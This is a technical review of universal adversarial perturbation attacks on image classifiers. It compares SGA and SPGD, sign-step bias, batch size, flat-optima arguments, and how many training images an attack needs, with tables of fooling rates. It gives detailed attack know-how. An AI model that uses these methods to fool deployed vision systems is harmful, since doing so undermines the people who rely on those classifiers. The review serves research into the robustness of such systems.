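Small mini-batches with sign steps follow the majority of images instead of the average. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an odd number of computers vote with the signs of their gradients, the winning sign is always the sign of the median gradient. In one of its examples, the average of (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2 is lowest at x = 4.33, but the voting method settles close to 2, the median of 1, 2 and 10. Single-image sign steps behave the same way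 over many updates, so a pixel value stops drifting when as many images push it up as down.

Following the majority may be reasonable for an attacker, since the fooling rate counts images and the loss is capped to stop a few of them from dominating. But that majority may consist of tiny gradients from images whose labels wouldn't change either way, and taking the sign gives them the same weight as gradients from images close to a decision boundary.

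The bias disappears if the noise in the gradient is symmetric around its mean and has a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues prove that each sign is then wrong at most half the time, and less often as S grows, where S is the ratio of the true gradient to the noise. The chance of a wrong sign is at most 1/2 − S/(2√3) for S up to about 1.15, and at most 2/(9S²) above that. Averaging B images multiplies S by √B. If S is 0.1 for a single image, the chance of a wrong sign is at most 47 percent for B = 1, 21 percent for B = 100 and 9 percent for B = 250.

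Averages of many independent numbers tend towards a symmetric bell curve, so the symmetry assumption becomes more plausible as B grows. Bernstein and colleagues checked the gradients of three randomly chosen weights while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128, and found that their distributions were close to symmetric. Pixel gradients in a universal attack could be distributed differently.

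*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger negative result for mini-batches of one. If the gradients of all the training examples share the same pattern of signs, or its exact reverse, sign steps can only move back and forth along one line. For a broad class of loss functions, they then never reach the optimum, whatever the step sizes. More recently, *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) shows that sign descent has an advantage over ordinary gradient descent in a simple model of language data with many rare words, but that mini-batches must be large enough for this advantage to appear.

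### Agreement, number of steps and fooling rate

Liu and colleagues applied this line of thought to universal perturbations. Their toy example has two successive gradients with four entries each:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
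| Sum of their signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two entries with the largest total gradients don't move, while the two smaller ones move by two steps. Adding the gradients first and taking the sign once would have raised all four. The paper calls this "gradient vanishing". But in deep learning, that term usually means that gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers.

They then ran the standard attack with different mini-batch sizes and measured three things. The first was the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive updates, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This similarity was low for small mini-batches and higher for large ones.

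Averaging alone would produce such a rise. In the simple model where every image's attack direction has a component c along one shared direction, the cosine between the averages of two separate mini-batches is about

$$\frac{c^2B}{c^2B+1-c^2}.$$

With c = 0.1, it is 0.09 for mini-batches of 10, 0.72 for 250 and 0.91 for 1,000.

The number of sign steps, the second measure, falls as the mini-batch size B grows, because the number of passes is fixed. Twenty passes over 10,000 images take 20,000 sign steps with B = 10, 800 with B = 250, and 20 if each mini-batch contains all the images.

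The third measure, the fooling rate averaged over five networks, rose with the mini-batch size at first, then fell when the mini-batches became very large. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to steadier gradients and fewer sign steps. These two changes happen together in the experiment, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

Changing batches often can also harm attacks that use no gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, the 2026 paper on evolutionary search, scores its candidate patterns on 64 images at a time. Using a new batch for every generation made the scores too erratic, because the best pattern on one batch could fail on the next. The final version keeps each batch for four generations, as a compromise between a fixed batch and a new one every generation. Evolutionary search only ranks candidates, so the sign bias can't be the cause, but noise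 in the ranking has a similar effect.

### Do very large batches lead to sharp optima?

To explain why the fooling rate falls again, which steadier gradients can't do, Liu and colleagues borrow an idea from research on training networks. The average loss forms a landscape over all possible perturbations, and the attacker climbs towards a peak. For new images, the peaks are in slightly different places. This shift hardly lowers the loss if the attacker's peak is broad, but lowers it a lot if the peak is narrow. To second order, the loss falls by half the curvature times the square of the shift, so on a peak with four times the curvature it falls four times as much. The noise from small mini-batches would shake the perturbation off narrow peaks, whereas the nearly exact gradients of very large ones would let it settle there.

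*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made this account prominent. It studied minima of the loss over network weights, rather than maxima over perturbations. Networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than those trained with small batches (32 to 512 examples), and their solutions lay in sharper minima. The paper argued that noise in the small-batch gradients caused the difference.

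Later work disputes both the effect and the explanation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) re-examined the large-batch gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes the rival view that the gap comes from making too few updates and disappears completely when the number of updates is adapted. The survey also cites ImageNet experiments in which mini-batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy when the step size was scaled with the batch size and training started with smaller steps.

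Whether flat minima generalise better is still unsettled. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that they can generalise poorly even in a well-behaved convex setting. It also repeats an older objection that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) lists several studies that found little correlation between sharpness and performance on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) finds that standard techniques for improving generalisation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better results. Researchers still use the hypothesis, and *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (October 2026) examines whether it holds for networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser.

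The rescaling objection is weaker for perturbations. The attacker adds v directly to the image pixels and the network is fixed, so two perturbations for the same network already have a common scale, and rescaling one changes its effect. But when most of a perturbation's values have reached the budget's limit of ±10, the loss may still be rising beyond the permitted region. If so, the perturbation isn't at an ordinary peak, and curvature alone doesn't describe what happens when the images change.

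Researchers have tested the idea on perturbations made for single images, but only by measuring how well they work on other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) measures flatness by the largest gradient near the perturbed image and reports that flatter maxima transfer better to other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) sampled 100 points around each perturbed image and found a very strong correlation between flatness and success on other networks. Measuring flatness by the spread of the loss values gave a stronger correlation than measuring it by the slope of the loss. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) warns that such measures can mislead, because the loss may be nearly constant close to the image and change steeply just beyond.

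No one appears to have published a similar test for universal perturbations. Liu and colleagues show that the fooling rate falls at very large B, but they don't measure the sharpness of any perturbation. Their curve also fits the simpler explanation that there were too few updates. With 20 updates of size 1, a value can reach the limit from zero only if at least ten more updates push it towards that limit than away from it, and there are few updates left to correct an early push in the wrong direction.

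Running each mini-batch size for the same number of updates could distinguish the two explanations. If the decline disappeared, sharpness would not be needed to explain it. If the decline remained, the fooling rates on the training images should be compared next. A perturbation at a sharp optimum should do well on those images and badly on new ones, whereas one whose optimisation was unfinished would do badly on both. Adding small random changes to each finished perturbation and recording the drop in loss would measure the sharpness directly.

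Some theory links noise to performance on unseen images without referring to flatness. In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (AAAI 2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected difference in loss between the training images and new ones is limited by how much the perturbation would change if the attacker replaced one training image. Their algorithm adds random Gaussian noise to the updates, and the bound they derive for it first falls exponentially as the updates continue, then rises slowly towards a constant. This supports the idea that noise can help. But the algorithm adds noise of a chosen size, so the result doesn't show that the noise from drawing small mini-batches has the same benefit.

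### Summing the gradients before taking the sign

Liu and colleagues wanted to combine the noise of small mini-batches with the steadiness of large ones. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), lets a temporary copy of the perturbation explore with small mini-batches, but changes the actual perturbation only once per large batch:

1. Start with v = 0 and draw an outer batch of 250 from the 10,000 training images.
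2. Make a copy u of v, and set a running total G to zero.
3. Draw a small inner batch from the 250 images and compute its average gradient g at u.
4. Move u by one sign step, u ← clip(u + α·sign(g)), and add the unsigned gradient g to G.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been M inner steps.
6. Discard u and update the perturbation once: v ← clip(v + α·sign(G)).
7. Continue with the next outer batch, making 20 passes over the training images.

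For VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the inner batch contains 10 images and M is 100, so each of the 250 images is used four times on average. For GoogLeNet, the inner batch contains 2 images and M is 250. For AlexNet, it contains 1 image and M is 500. SGA and SPGD both make 800 updates to the actual perturbation.

The signs inside the loop still have the small-batch bias, but they only affect where the algorithm measures the next gradient. The final step depends on G, which keeps the size of every gradient. If the pixel in the earlier example had the same gradients wherever the algorithm measured them, G would almost always have the correct sign.

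However, G averages the gradients along u's path, so it is not just a more accurate estimate of the gradient at v. With a hundred inner steps of size 1 and a budget of 10, u can cross the whole permitted range before the algorithm discards it. Following G in the outer step could help the algorithm avoid an optimum that exists only for a few images, but if the path strays far from v, G may be a poor guide to the best direction at v.

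Karimireddy and colleagues have a remedy for network training that needs no extra gradients. Their algorithm stores the part of each gradient that the sign discarded and adds it to the next one. In the toy example, the large entries would keep accumulating until they outweighed the others. They prove that this restores the convergence rate of ordinary gradient descent. Liu and colleagues don't compare SGA with this method.

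### Results with 10,000 images

Liu and colleagues trained one perturbation on each of five networks and tested each on all five, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The perturbation budget was 10, and both methods used the clipped loss.

| Network used for training | SPGD, same network | SGA, same network | SPGD, average of five | SGA, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.97% | 97.23% | 56.38% | 61.71% |
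| GoogLeNet | 90.70% | 90.64% | 68.56% | 73.57% |
| VGG-16 | 93.45% | 98.04% | 62.05% | 68.17% |
| VGG-19 | 92.94% | 97.39% | 62.06% | 66.86% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.75% | 93.16% | 68.07% | 72.83% |

The averages rise by about five to six points, mostly because of gains on the four networks not used in training. For the perturbation trained on VGG-16, VGG-16 itself accounts for only about 15 percent of the gain. On unseen images for the same network used in training, SGA's improvement ranges from zero on GoogLeNet to 4.6 points on VGG-16. The results therefore support SGA more strongly as a way to improve transfer between networks than as a way to close the gap between training images and unseen ones. SGA's advantage was larger with only 500 training images.

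SGA also computes more gradients, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. They ran the same inner loop but kept the explored copy u as the new perturbation, whereas SGA discards u and takes one step along the summed gradient. This variant, which amounts to SPGD with mini-batches of 10, computes as many gradients as SGA but did markedly worse. The result suggests that, for small mini-batches, adding gradients before taking the sign works better than taking many sign steps.

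In the inner loop for VGG-16, batches of 10 images gave the highest average among the sizes tested (2, 5, 10 and 20). The average peaked when each image was used four times per loop. A moderate batch size and number of steps also worked best in tests on the other networks.

Liu and colleagues don't compare SGA with SPGD run on mini-batches of 250 for four times as many passes, which would match the number of gradients. On VGG-16, SGA computes about 800,000 single-image gradients, compared with 200,000 for SPGD. They report that SGA took 1 hour 13 minutes and SPGD took 25 minutes. They consider the extra time negligible because an attacker spends it only once per perturbation. That is reasonable for the attacker, but it doesn't show how well SPGD would have done with the same running time.

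In the paper's main comparison with earlier attacks, the average is 95.93 percent when each perturbation attacks its own network. The figure for each network matches the one for a version of SGA with momentum. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one before taking the sign, with weights that shrink by a tenth at each step, so it also uses images from outside the current mini-batch. SPGD also improves with momentum.

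| | Same network, average of five runs | Same network, with momentum | VGG-16 perturbation on five networks | VGG-16 perturbation, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 95.2% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 95.9% | 68.2% | 69.3% |

Momentum shrinks SGA's lead on the attacked network from 2.5 points to 0.8 and adds almost no computing time. An attacker who only cares about one known network can therefore use it to get most of the improvement with much less computation than SGA needs. SGA still leads by about four points in the VGG-16 average over five networks.

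The best earlier attack in the main comparison, AT-UAP, averages 94.88 percent. It uses Adam, which has momentum built in, so comparing it with the momentum version of SGA is fair. Without momentum, SGA would still be ahead of AT-UAP on average, but slightly behind on GoogLeNet.

### The 2025 rerun

Zhang and colleagues reran both methods with 10,000 images as baselines for their own method. For AlexNet perturbations, SGA averaged 60.66 percent, slightly below SPGD's 61.50 percent. In the original paper, SGA had been more than five points ahead.

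The change is almost entirely in the baseline. SGA's average differs by about one point between the two papers, while SPGD's rose from 56.38 percent in 2023 to 61.50 percent in the rerun. For GoogLeNet, however, SPGD fell from 68.56 to 62.79 percent. Results for nominally the same method rose by 5.1 points on one network and fell by 5.8 on another, and each shift is about as large as the improvement that Liu and colleagues credit to SGA.

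The mini-batch size was 125 in the rerun and 250 in the original. For a given number of passes through the data, halving the mini-batch doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier. On the evidence above, this could help or hurt, depending on how much the gradients vary between images for that network. For perturbations trained on several networks at once, SPGD fooled AlexNet on 71.02 percent of images in the rerun and 93.77 percent in the original. This gap is so large that the experiments probably also differed in something other than mini-batch size.

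The choice of loss function matters nearly as much as the choice between the two algorithms. Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the logit loss, which uses the network's raw scores instead of probabilities. For VGG-16, this raised SPGD's average from 62.05 to 64.49 percent and lowered SGA's slightly, from 68.17 to 67.51 percent, so SGA's lead fell from 6.1 points to 3.0. On GoogLeNet itself, SGA with the logit loss fooled the network on fewer images than SPGD did, 86.54 against 88.88 percent.

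Liu and colleagues also tuned SGA more than SPGD in the original comparison. They chose SGA's inner batch size and number of inner steps separately for different networks, but used the same step size, cap and mini-batch size for SPGD throughout. They report one fooling rate for each perturbation, with no spread over repeated runs. Testing on 50,000 images measures each perturbation's rate precisely, but doesn't show how much the rate would change with another random order of mini-batches. The 0.84-point difference in the AlexNet rerun could therefore be due to chance. SGA's consistent lead on all five networks in the 2023 experiments is harder to explain by chance, but a fairer test would tune SPGD's mini-batch size for each network and give both methods the same number of gradients.

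## How many images are needed, and does it matter which?

Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on five networks. With 500 training images, the attacks fooled the networks on 17 to 94 percent of unseen ImageNet images. The number of images an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the attack and the network. Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2023, and even the measurements from 2025 use older networks such as ResNet-152.

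### Fooling rates from 32 to 10,000 images

Several of the attacks that researchers have tested on small sets work differently from SPGD and the singular-vector method.

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) train a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers into a perturbation. GAP, one of the attacks Liu and colleagues compare, also uses a generator.

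*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker sees only the label the classifier returns. The method picks a diagonal stripe in one colour channel, tries adding it to the perturbation and subtracting it from the perturbation, and keeps whichever version changes more labels.

*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) combines the usual pattern with a slight warp that moves pixels by the same small distances in every image.

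The table shows their results next to those of the 2017 image-by-image algorithm, the averages from Liu and colleagues, and three ResNet-152 results from the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues. AT-UAP is a 2022 attack that combines tailored and universal perturbations.

| Attack | Network | Training images | Budget | Test images | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | GoogLeNet | 10,000 | max norm 10 | 50,000 ImageNet | 78.9% |
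| 2017 algorithm | GoogLeNet | 500 | not specified | 50,000 ImageNet | over 30% |
| Generator (Hayes and Danezis) | ResNet-101 | 50 | 4% of image's max norm | 10,000 CIFAR-10 | 17.1% |
| Generator (Hayes and Danezis) | ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4% of image's max norm | 10,000 CIFAR-10 | 80.2% |
| Label-only | VGG-16 | 32 | 2-norm 4,000 | 10,000 ImageNet | over 50% |
| Label-only | VGG-16 | 500 | 2-norm 3,912 | 10,000 ImageNet | 77.4% |
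| Pattern and warp | GoogLeNet | 500 | max norm 7.65, plus warp | 50,000 ImageNet | over 60% |
| Pattern and warp | GoogLeNet | 1,000 | max norm 7.65, plus warp | 50,000 ImageNet | about 80% |
| Pattern and warp | GoogLeNet | 1,000 | max norm 10.2, plus warp | 50,000 ImageNet | over 95% |
| 2017 algorithm | average of five | 500 | max norm 10 | 50,000 ImageNet | 28.68% |
| GAP | average of five | 500 | max norm 10 | 50,000 ImageNet | 65.57% |
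| SPGD | average of five | 500 | max norm 10 | 50,000 ImageNet | 62.98% |
| SGA | average of five | 500 | max norm 10 | 50,000 ImageNet | 78.60% |
| SPGD | ResNet-152 | 10,000 | max norm 10 | ImageNet validation | 90.33% |
| SPGD | ResNet-152 | 500 | max norm 10 | ImageNet validation | 18.87% |
| AT-UAP | ResNet-152 | 500 | max norm 10 | ImageNet validation | 80.49% |

The last column mixes three measures. Hayes and Danezis report the network's error rate, which includes mistakes it makes without any attack. Their ResNet-101 gets 6.25 percent of clean images wrong, so the pattern trained on 50 images may have added only about 11 percentage points. Wu and colleagues count only images that the network originally classified correctly. The other papers use the ordinary fooling rate.

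The label-only attack's budget is a much larger number than the usual one only because it is measured in the 2-norm instead of the max norm. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 has a max norm of 10 and a 2-norm of 3,880. However, a 2-norm budget lets the attacker change fewer pixels by larger amounts, which a max-norm budget forbids.

Surprisingly, 32 images and no gradients are enough to fool the networks on half of all pictures. One likely reason is that the attack searches a much smaller space. Every pixel in a stripe changes by the same amount, so the pattern for a 224 by 224 image has 224 adjustable numbers per colour channel, or 672 in all. With one sign per stripe, the union bound for a gap of ten points falls from 5.2 million images to about 23,000. That is still far more than 32, but a method limited to stripes has fewer ways to fit the details of a few pictures. Diagonal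 stripes also work well on these networks because, according to Wu and colleagues, the early layers respond strongly to them.

The warp adds about 100,000 adjustable numbers but reduces the number of images needed, so having fewer adjustable numbers can't be the only reason an attack needs fewer images. With 1,000 images, the combined attack matched the pattern alone with 4,000, even though the pattern alone had a larger max-norm budget. The warp must vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, which may be why it doesn't overfit. It also lets the attacker change images in a way the max norm doesn't measure, so part of the gain comes from a larger overall budget.

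### Training images and unseen images

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the generalisation gap for six networks under both budgets, using 10,000 training images. The twelve gaps ranged from −1.1 to 2.4 percentage points and averaged 0.6. For example, the perturbation for VGG-F under the 2-norm budget fooled the network on a slightly higher share of unseen images than of training images.

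Hayes and Danezis used 40,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all from the ImageNet validation set. They tried their generator and the 2017 algorithm on three networks, again under both budgets. Their gaps ranged from −0.1 to 2.9 points and averaged 0.9. Quadrupling the training set from 10,000 images brought no visible improvement, presumably because the gap was already so small. A rate measured on 10,000 images can vary by nearly a point by chance.

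The gap between training and unseen images was probably far larger with 500 images. The 2017 paper gives only the fooling rate on unseen images, "more than 30%", but the algorithm normally runs until it has fooled a chosen share of its training images. If it stopped near 80%, as it did with 10,000 images, the gap was about 50 points.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), a small reproduction, attributes its low fooling rate to a different cause, having only 1,000 training images. It ran the 2017 algorithm on VGG-11 with 50 images from each of 20 classes and reached 56 percent, short of its 80 percent target. A shortage of images could explain this if 56 percent is the rate on new images, but not if it is the rate on the training images, which is the rate the algorithm checks before stopping. One pattern should fool a network more easily on fewer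 images, as Mak and colleagues' theorem on batch optimism implies. If 56 percent is the training rate, the more likely causes would be too few passes or a network that is harder to attack.

### Five hundred images on five networks

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, results differ greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. In the table below, each perturbation attacks the network it was computed on.

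| Network | 2017 algorithm, 500 | GAP, 500 | SPGD, 500 | SPGD, 10,000 | SGA, 500 | SGA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.33% | 86.89% | 92.35% | 95.97% | 94.03% | 97.23% |
| GoogLeNet | 16.61% | 57.07% | 41.68% | 90.70% | 68.33% | 90.64% |
| VGG-16 | 25.29% | 70.40% | 81.70% | 93.45% | 89.83% | 98.04% |
| VGG-19 | 25.04% | 65.89% | 75.74% | 92.94% | 88.70% | 97.39% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.11% | 47.58% | 23.44% | 90.75% | 52.12% | 93.16% |

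When SPGD has 500 training images instead of 10,000, its fooling rate drops by less than four points on AlexNet but by 67 on ResNet-152. With 10,000 images, all five perturbations have fooling rates above 90 percent, so the rate at that size is a poor guide to how many images an attacker needs. Perhaps the deeper networks' gradients vary more in direction from image to image, which would make a shared direction harder to find. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this separately for each network.

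The ranking of the attacks also changes with the number of images, so a comparison at 10,000 images is a poor guide to which attack works best with 500. With 10,000, SPGD averages 92.8 percent and GAP 78.9. With 500, GAP is slightly ahead, because it loses only 20 points on ResNet-152. GAP uses a generator network, which tends to produce regular patterns, and this could keep it from overfitting to individual images.

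These figures vary between papers at least as much as those at 10,000 images. When Liu and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm with 500 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on 16.61 percent of pictures, about half the rate the original paper reports. Wu and colleagues got 57.78 percent from the same algorithm on VGG-16 with 500 images, compared with 25.29 percent here, but they used a different kind of budget and a different success measure.

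### Too few images or too few updates?

SPGD makes a set number of passes over its training images, so a smaller set also means fewer updates. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports 20 passes and mini-batches of 125, which gives 1,600 updates for 10,000 images and 80 for 500. SPGD's fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell from 90.33 percent with the larger set to 18.87 percent with the smaller one, and either the lack of images or the lack of updates could be responsible. The 2023 paper has the same problem, with updates that would fall from 800 to 40. Both papers give the number of passes once and don't specify whether it changed for the smaller set. Liu and colleagues have released their code, which may show what they ran.

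Such a small number of updates could matter a lot. Each update changes every pixel value in the perturbation by 1, and the limit is 10. If the mini-batch gradient has the right sign 55 percent of the time, a value moves an average of 4 units in the right direction after 40 updates and 8 after 80, ignoring the limit. Many values would still be well short of the limit when the run ended, and some would have the wrong sign.

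Other results suggest that the number of updates doesn't fully explain the differences. The 80-update run in the 2025 paper did slightly worse on ResNet-152 than the 40-update run in the 2023 paper, at 18.87 against 23.44 percent. SGA updates its perturbation only as often as SPGD, yet it fooled VGG-16 on 89.83 percent of pictures after training on 500 images. If it made 20 passes, 40 updates were enough on that network, although SGA computes four times as many gradients to choose them.

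In the 2025 comparison, AT-UAP's fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell only from 92.07 to 80.49 percent when it was trained on 500 images. Five hundred images are therefore enough to train a pattern that fools the network on four in five unseen images. SPGD used them badly, reaching only 18.87 percent. It may have stopped too early or fitted the 500 images too closely.

Two more runs would separate the effect of the images from that of the updates:

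| Training images | 80 updates | 1,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.87% (20 passes) | no result (400 passes) |
| 10,000 | no result (1 pass) | 90.33% (20 passes) |

The table assumes that the 2025 paper used 20 passes for both sets. If a single pass over 10,000 images also gave around 19 percent, the number of updates would explain the collapse, whereas a result close to 90 percent would mean that the extra images mattered. The other run, 400 passes over 500 images, would show whether the attacker can make up for a small set with more computation. It needs 200,000 single-image gradients, the same as SPGD's standard run, which took Liu and colleagues 25 minutes.

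If a pattern fools few unseen images, its fooling rate on the 500 training images would help to explain why. A pattern that fools most of the training images has overfitted, and further passes could make it worse, while one that fools few of them needs more training. An attacker could also set aside 100 of the 500 images and stop training when the fooling rate on those 100 begins to fall, although a rate measured on so few images is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

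Shafahi and colleagues' 2018 paper comes closest to comparing training sets of different sizes at an equal number of updates. Its runs on 500 images made ten times as many passes over the data as the others. With the same mini-batch size, that gives them as many updates as a run on 5,000 images and more than a run on 1,000 or 2,000. The attack still became much stronger once the training images outnumbered the 1,000 classes, so in these experiments a larger set helped even without extra updates.

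The same imbalance affects the generator of Hayes and Danezis, whose settings list 500 passes with mini-batches of 128. Fifty images fit in a single mini-batch, which gives 500 updates, whereas 10,000 images give about 39,000. Hayes and Danezis write that the amount of data does not significantly affect the attack, but their own figures rise from 17.1 to 80.2 percent. They also found that mini-batches of 16 to 128 did about equally well on CIFAR-10. At a fixed number of passes, mini-batches of 16 give eight times as many updates as mini-batches of 128, so the generator probably had enough updates on the full training set, but 500 may still have been too few for the 50-image run.

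Small training sets can also work well. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) attacked ResNet-50 with a generator and with a directly optimised pattern. Varying the number of training images had little effect on either method, and both worked well with only 100. The same was true of a targeted attack meant to make the network classify every picture as a grey owl. These results are hard to reconcile with SPGD's collapse on ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, unless the loss or the training schedule explains the difference. In the label-only experiments, which kept the number of iterations at 1,000, the fooling rate did rise steadily as the training set grew from 32 to 256 images. But if that attack split its images into mini-batches, an option the paper describes, the larger sets still had more updates.

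With large training sets, adding more images stops helping. Liu and colleagues found that the fooling rate of both SPGD and SGA levelled off as they added training images, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2025. The missing update counts matter less here because, at a fixed number of passes, a larger set brings both more images and more updates, so a flat curve means that neither helps any longer. However, Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations on VGG-16 and plotted the average fooling rate over five networks. The other four were not used in training, so the average may level off because transfer to them is limited, while the rate on VGG-16 is still rising.

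The singular-vector attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets levelled off at about 16 images, but at a much lower fooling rate. Comparing attacks requires looking at both where the curve flattens and the fooling rate it reaches. An attack that levels off at 60 percent with 16 images is the better choice when only 16 images are available, but not when there are 10,000.

### Does every class need an image?

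Shafahi and colleagues' threshold is one image per class, and Kuvshinova and colleagues attributed SPGD's poor results with 256 images to having fewer images than classes. This rule may hold for SPGD on certain networks, but other results don't fit it. SPGD fooled AlexNet on 92 percent of pictures using 500 images, which is also fewer than one per class. The label-only attack passed 50 percent with 32 images. The generator of Hayes and Danezis did badly with 50 CIFAR-10 images, even though that is five per class.

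Training on several classes should help because it favors perturbations that work on images of any class. A perturbation can change a label by lowering the score of the correct class or by raising the score of a wrong one. Suppose the budget allows either a pattern that lowers the score for "dog" by 5 or one that raises the score for "sea lion" by 4 on every picture. If all the training images show dogs, the first pattern has the larger effect, but it does nothing to pictures of trucks. With equal numbers of dogs and trucks, its average effect falls to 2.5, which is less than the second pattern's 4. With 50 equally common classes, it falls to 0.1.

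In this example, two classes are enough to lead the attacker towards a pattern that works on everything, and 1,000 classes is not a special threshold. Real networks have many related classes, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet, so training on two similar classes might still lead the attacker to a pattern that fails on other classes. A few dozen unrelated classes should probably be enough.

The example implies that perturbations trained on a single class do worse on other classes. In the only related measurement, Park and colleagues found almost no difference between perturbations from one class and from mixed classes. But they measured how well a second network learned from the perturbed images. They also gave every perturbation a target label, so it couldn't succeed merely by lowering the score for "dog". A direct test would be to train an untargeted perturbation on one ImageNet class and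 compare its fooling rate on that class with its rate on the other 999.

### Ten per class or a random draw?

The standard training set contains 10,000 images, exactly ten from each ImageNet class. This hardly differs from choosing 10,000 images at random. Only about one random set in 20 would leave out a class, and most classes would have between 4 and 17 images.

With 500 images the two methods differ more. Liu and colleagues chose their smaller set at random. Each class has a 61 percent chance of being absent from a random draw of 500, so the draw covers only about 394 classes. Wu and colleagues required a different label for every image, so their 500 images cover 500 classes. With 64 images the difference nearly disappears again, because a random draw covers about 62 classes.

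Balancing the classes also makes the batch objective more accurate for any fixed pattern, because a random draw may include too many images from classes that are easy to fool. If differences between classes account for 20 percent of the variation in the loss, balancing removes that part and reduces the sampling error by 11 percent, as much as using 25 percent more images would. The benefit is smaller when the classes differ less. No published experiment seems to compare balanced and random sampling directly.

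Balanced sampling needs labels, or at least the network's own predictions, which the attacker usually has. It takes almost no extra work, so attackers have little reason to avoid it, but it can't explain a difference as large as the one between AT-UAP and SPGD.

### Variation between draws

Shafahi and colleagues repeated each ImageNet experiment with five random subsets of the training data. Most other figures in this area come from a single perturbation, so a difference of a few points between two training set sizes could reflect which images the researchers happened to draw.

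Changing only the order of the images can produce a very different pattern, so getting different patterns from two different draws is no evidence that the choice of images matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five GoogLeNet patterns by reshuffling the same images, and the normalised inner products between them were at most 0.1. For two patterns made only of +10 and −10, an inner product of 0.1 means that they agree on 55 percent of the values, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Yet all five met the same target fooling rate, and the researchers note that they look alike.

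The spread of the fooling rates is a better test. One could compute five perturbations from five separate draws of images, and another five from one draw in five different orders, then test all ten on the same 50,000 images. The spread in the first group would include the effects of both the choice of images and their order, while the spread in the second would include only the effect of order. With five runs in each group, the first spread would have to be about two and a half times the second to be distinguishable from chance, so detecting a smaller effect would take more runs. The choice of images probably matters most for sets of a few dozen, where one unusual image has the most influence.

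### Giving some images more weight

Attackers could also choose images deliberately, or give some more weight than others. Existing methods already weight images unequally during optimisation. The 2017 algorithm skips any image whose label has changed, and the loss of Hayes and Danezis likewise stops counting an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. SPGD's capped loss stops counting an image only much later, when its original label has become very improbable.

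Zhang, Ruan and colleagues replace the cap with a gradual reduction in an image's weight as its loss grows. They maximise the average of log(1 + ℓ), where ℓ is an image's cross-entropy loss. This multiplies each image's gradient by 1/(1 + ℓ). An image whose original label still has a probability of 60 percent has a loss of 0.51 and a weight of 0.66, while one with a loss of 9 has a weight of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, this objective did better than plain cross-entropy for most of the training and converged faster. They didn't test whether it reduces the number of images needed.

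All these weights depend on how well the current perturbation works on an image, not on how typical the image is of those the attacker will meet later. An image on which no perturbation works keeps its full weight even if nothing like it appears again. A few such images hardly matter among 10,000, but in a batch of 32 each one makes up 3 percent of the objective.

Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have done little on how to select training images. The closest is the 2026 paper on evolutionary search, *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, which sets a schedule for changing the images. Its search ran for 64 generations with a new batch of 64 images every four generations, so at most 1,024 different images influenced the result. The perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8 to 40.6 percent. The paper lists as a limitation that the small batches can't cover all ImageNet classes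 in any one generation. It suggests averaging each candidate's score over several mini-batches, or finding a reasonable pattern on one fixed batch and then refining it on changing ones.

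## Can altering the images or the model make a small set go further?

A perturbation trained on a few hundred images can exploit details that are rare in other images. To discourage this, an attacker can alter the training images slightly so that the perturbation works less well on them, and can also alter the network's weights. A perturbation that still works despite these changes is less likely to depend on details peculiar to the training images.

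Attacks on single images had already altered both the images and the model. In *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) randomly resize and pad the image and also vary the network, because tailored perturbations easily overfit to one network and one pattern of data. AT-UAP (2022) and DM-UAP (2025) apply the idea to universal perturbations. With 500 images, both do far better than SPGD, but they also differ from it in other ways.

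### Moving each image towards its own label

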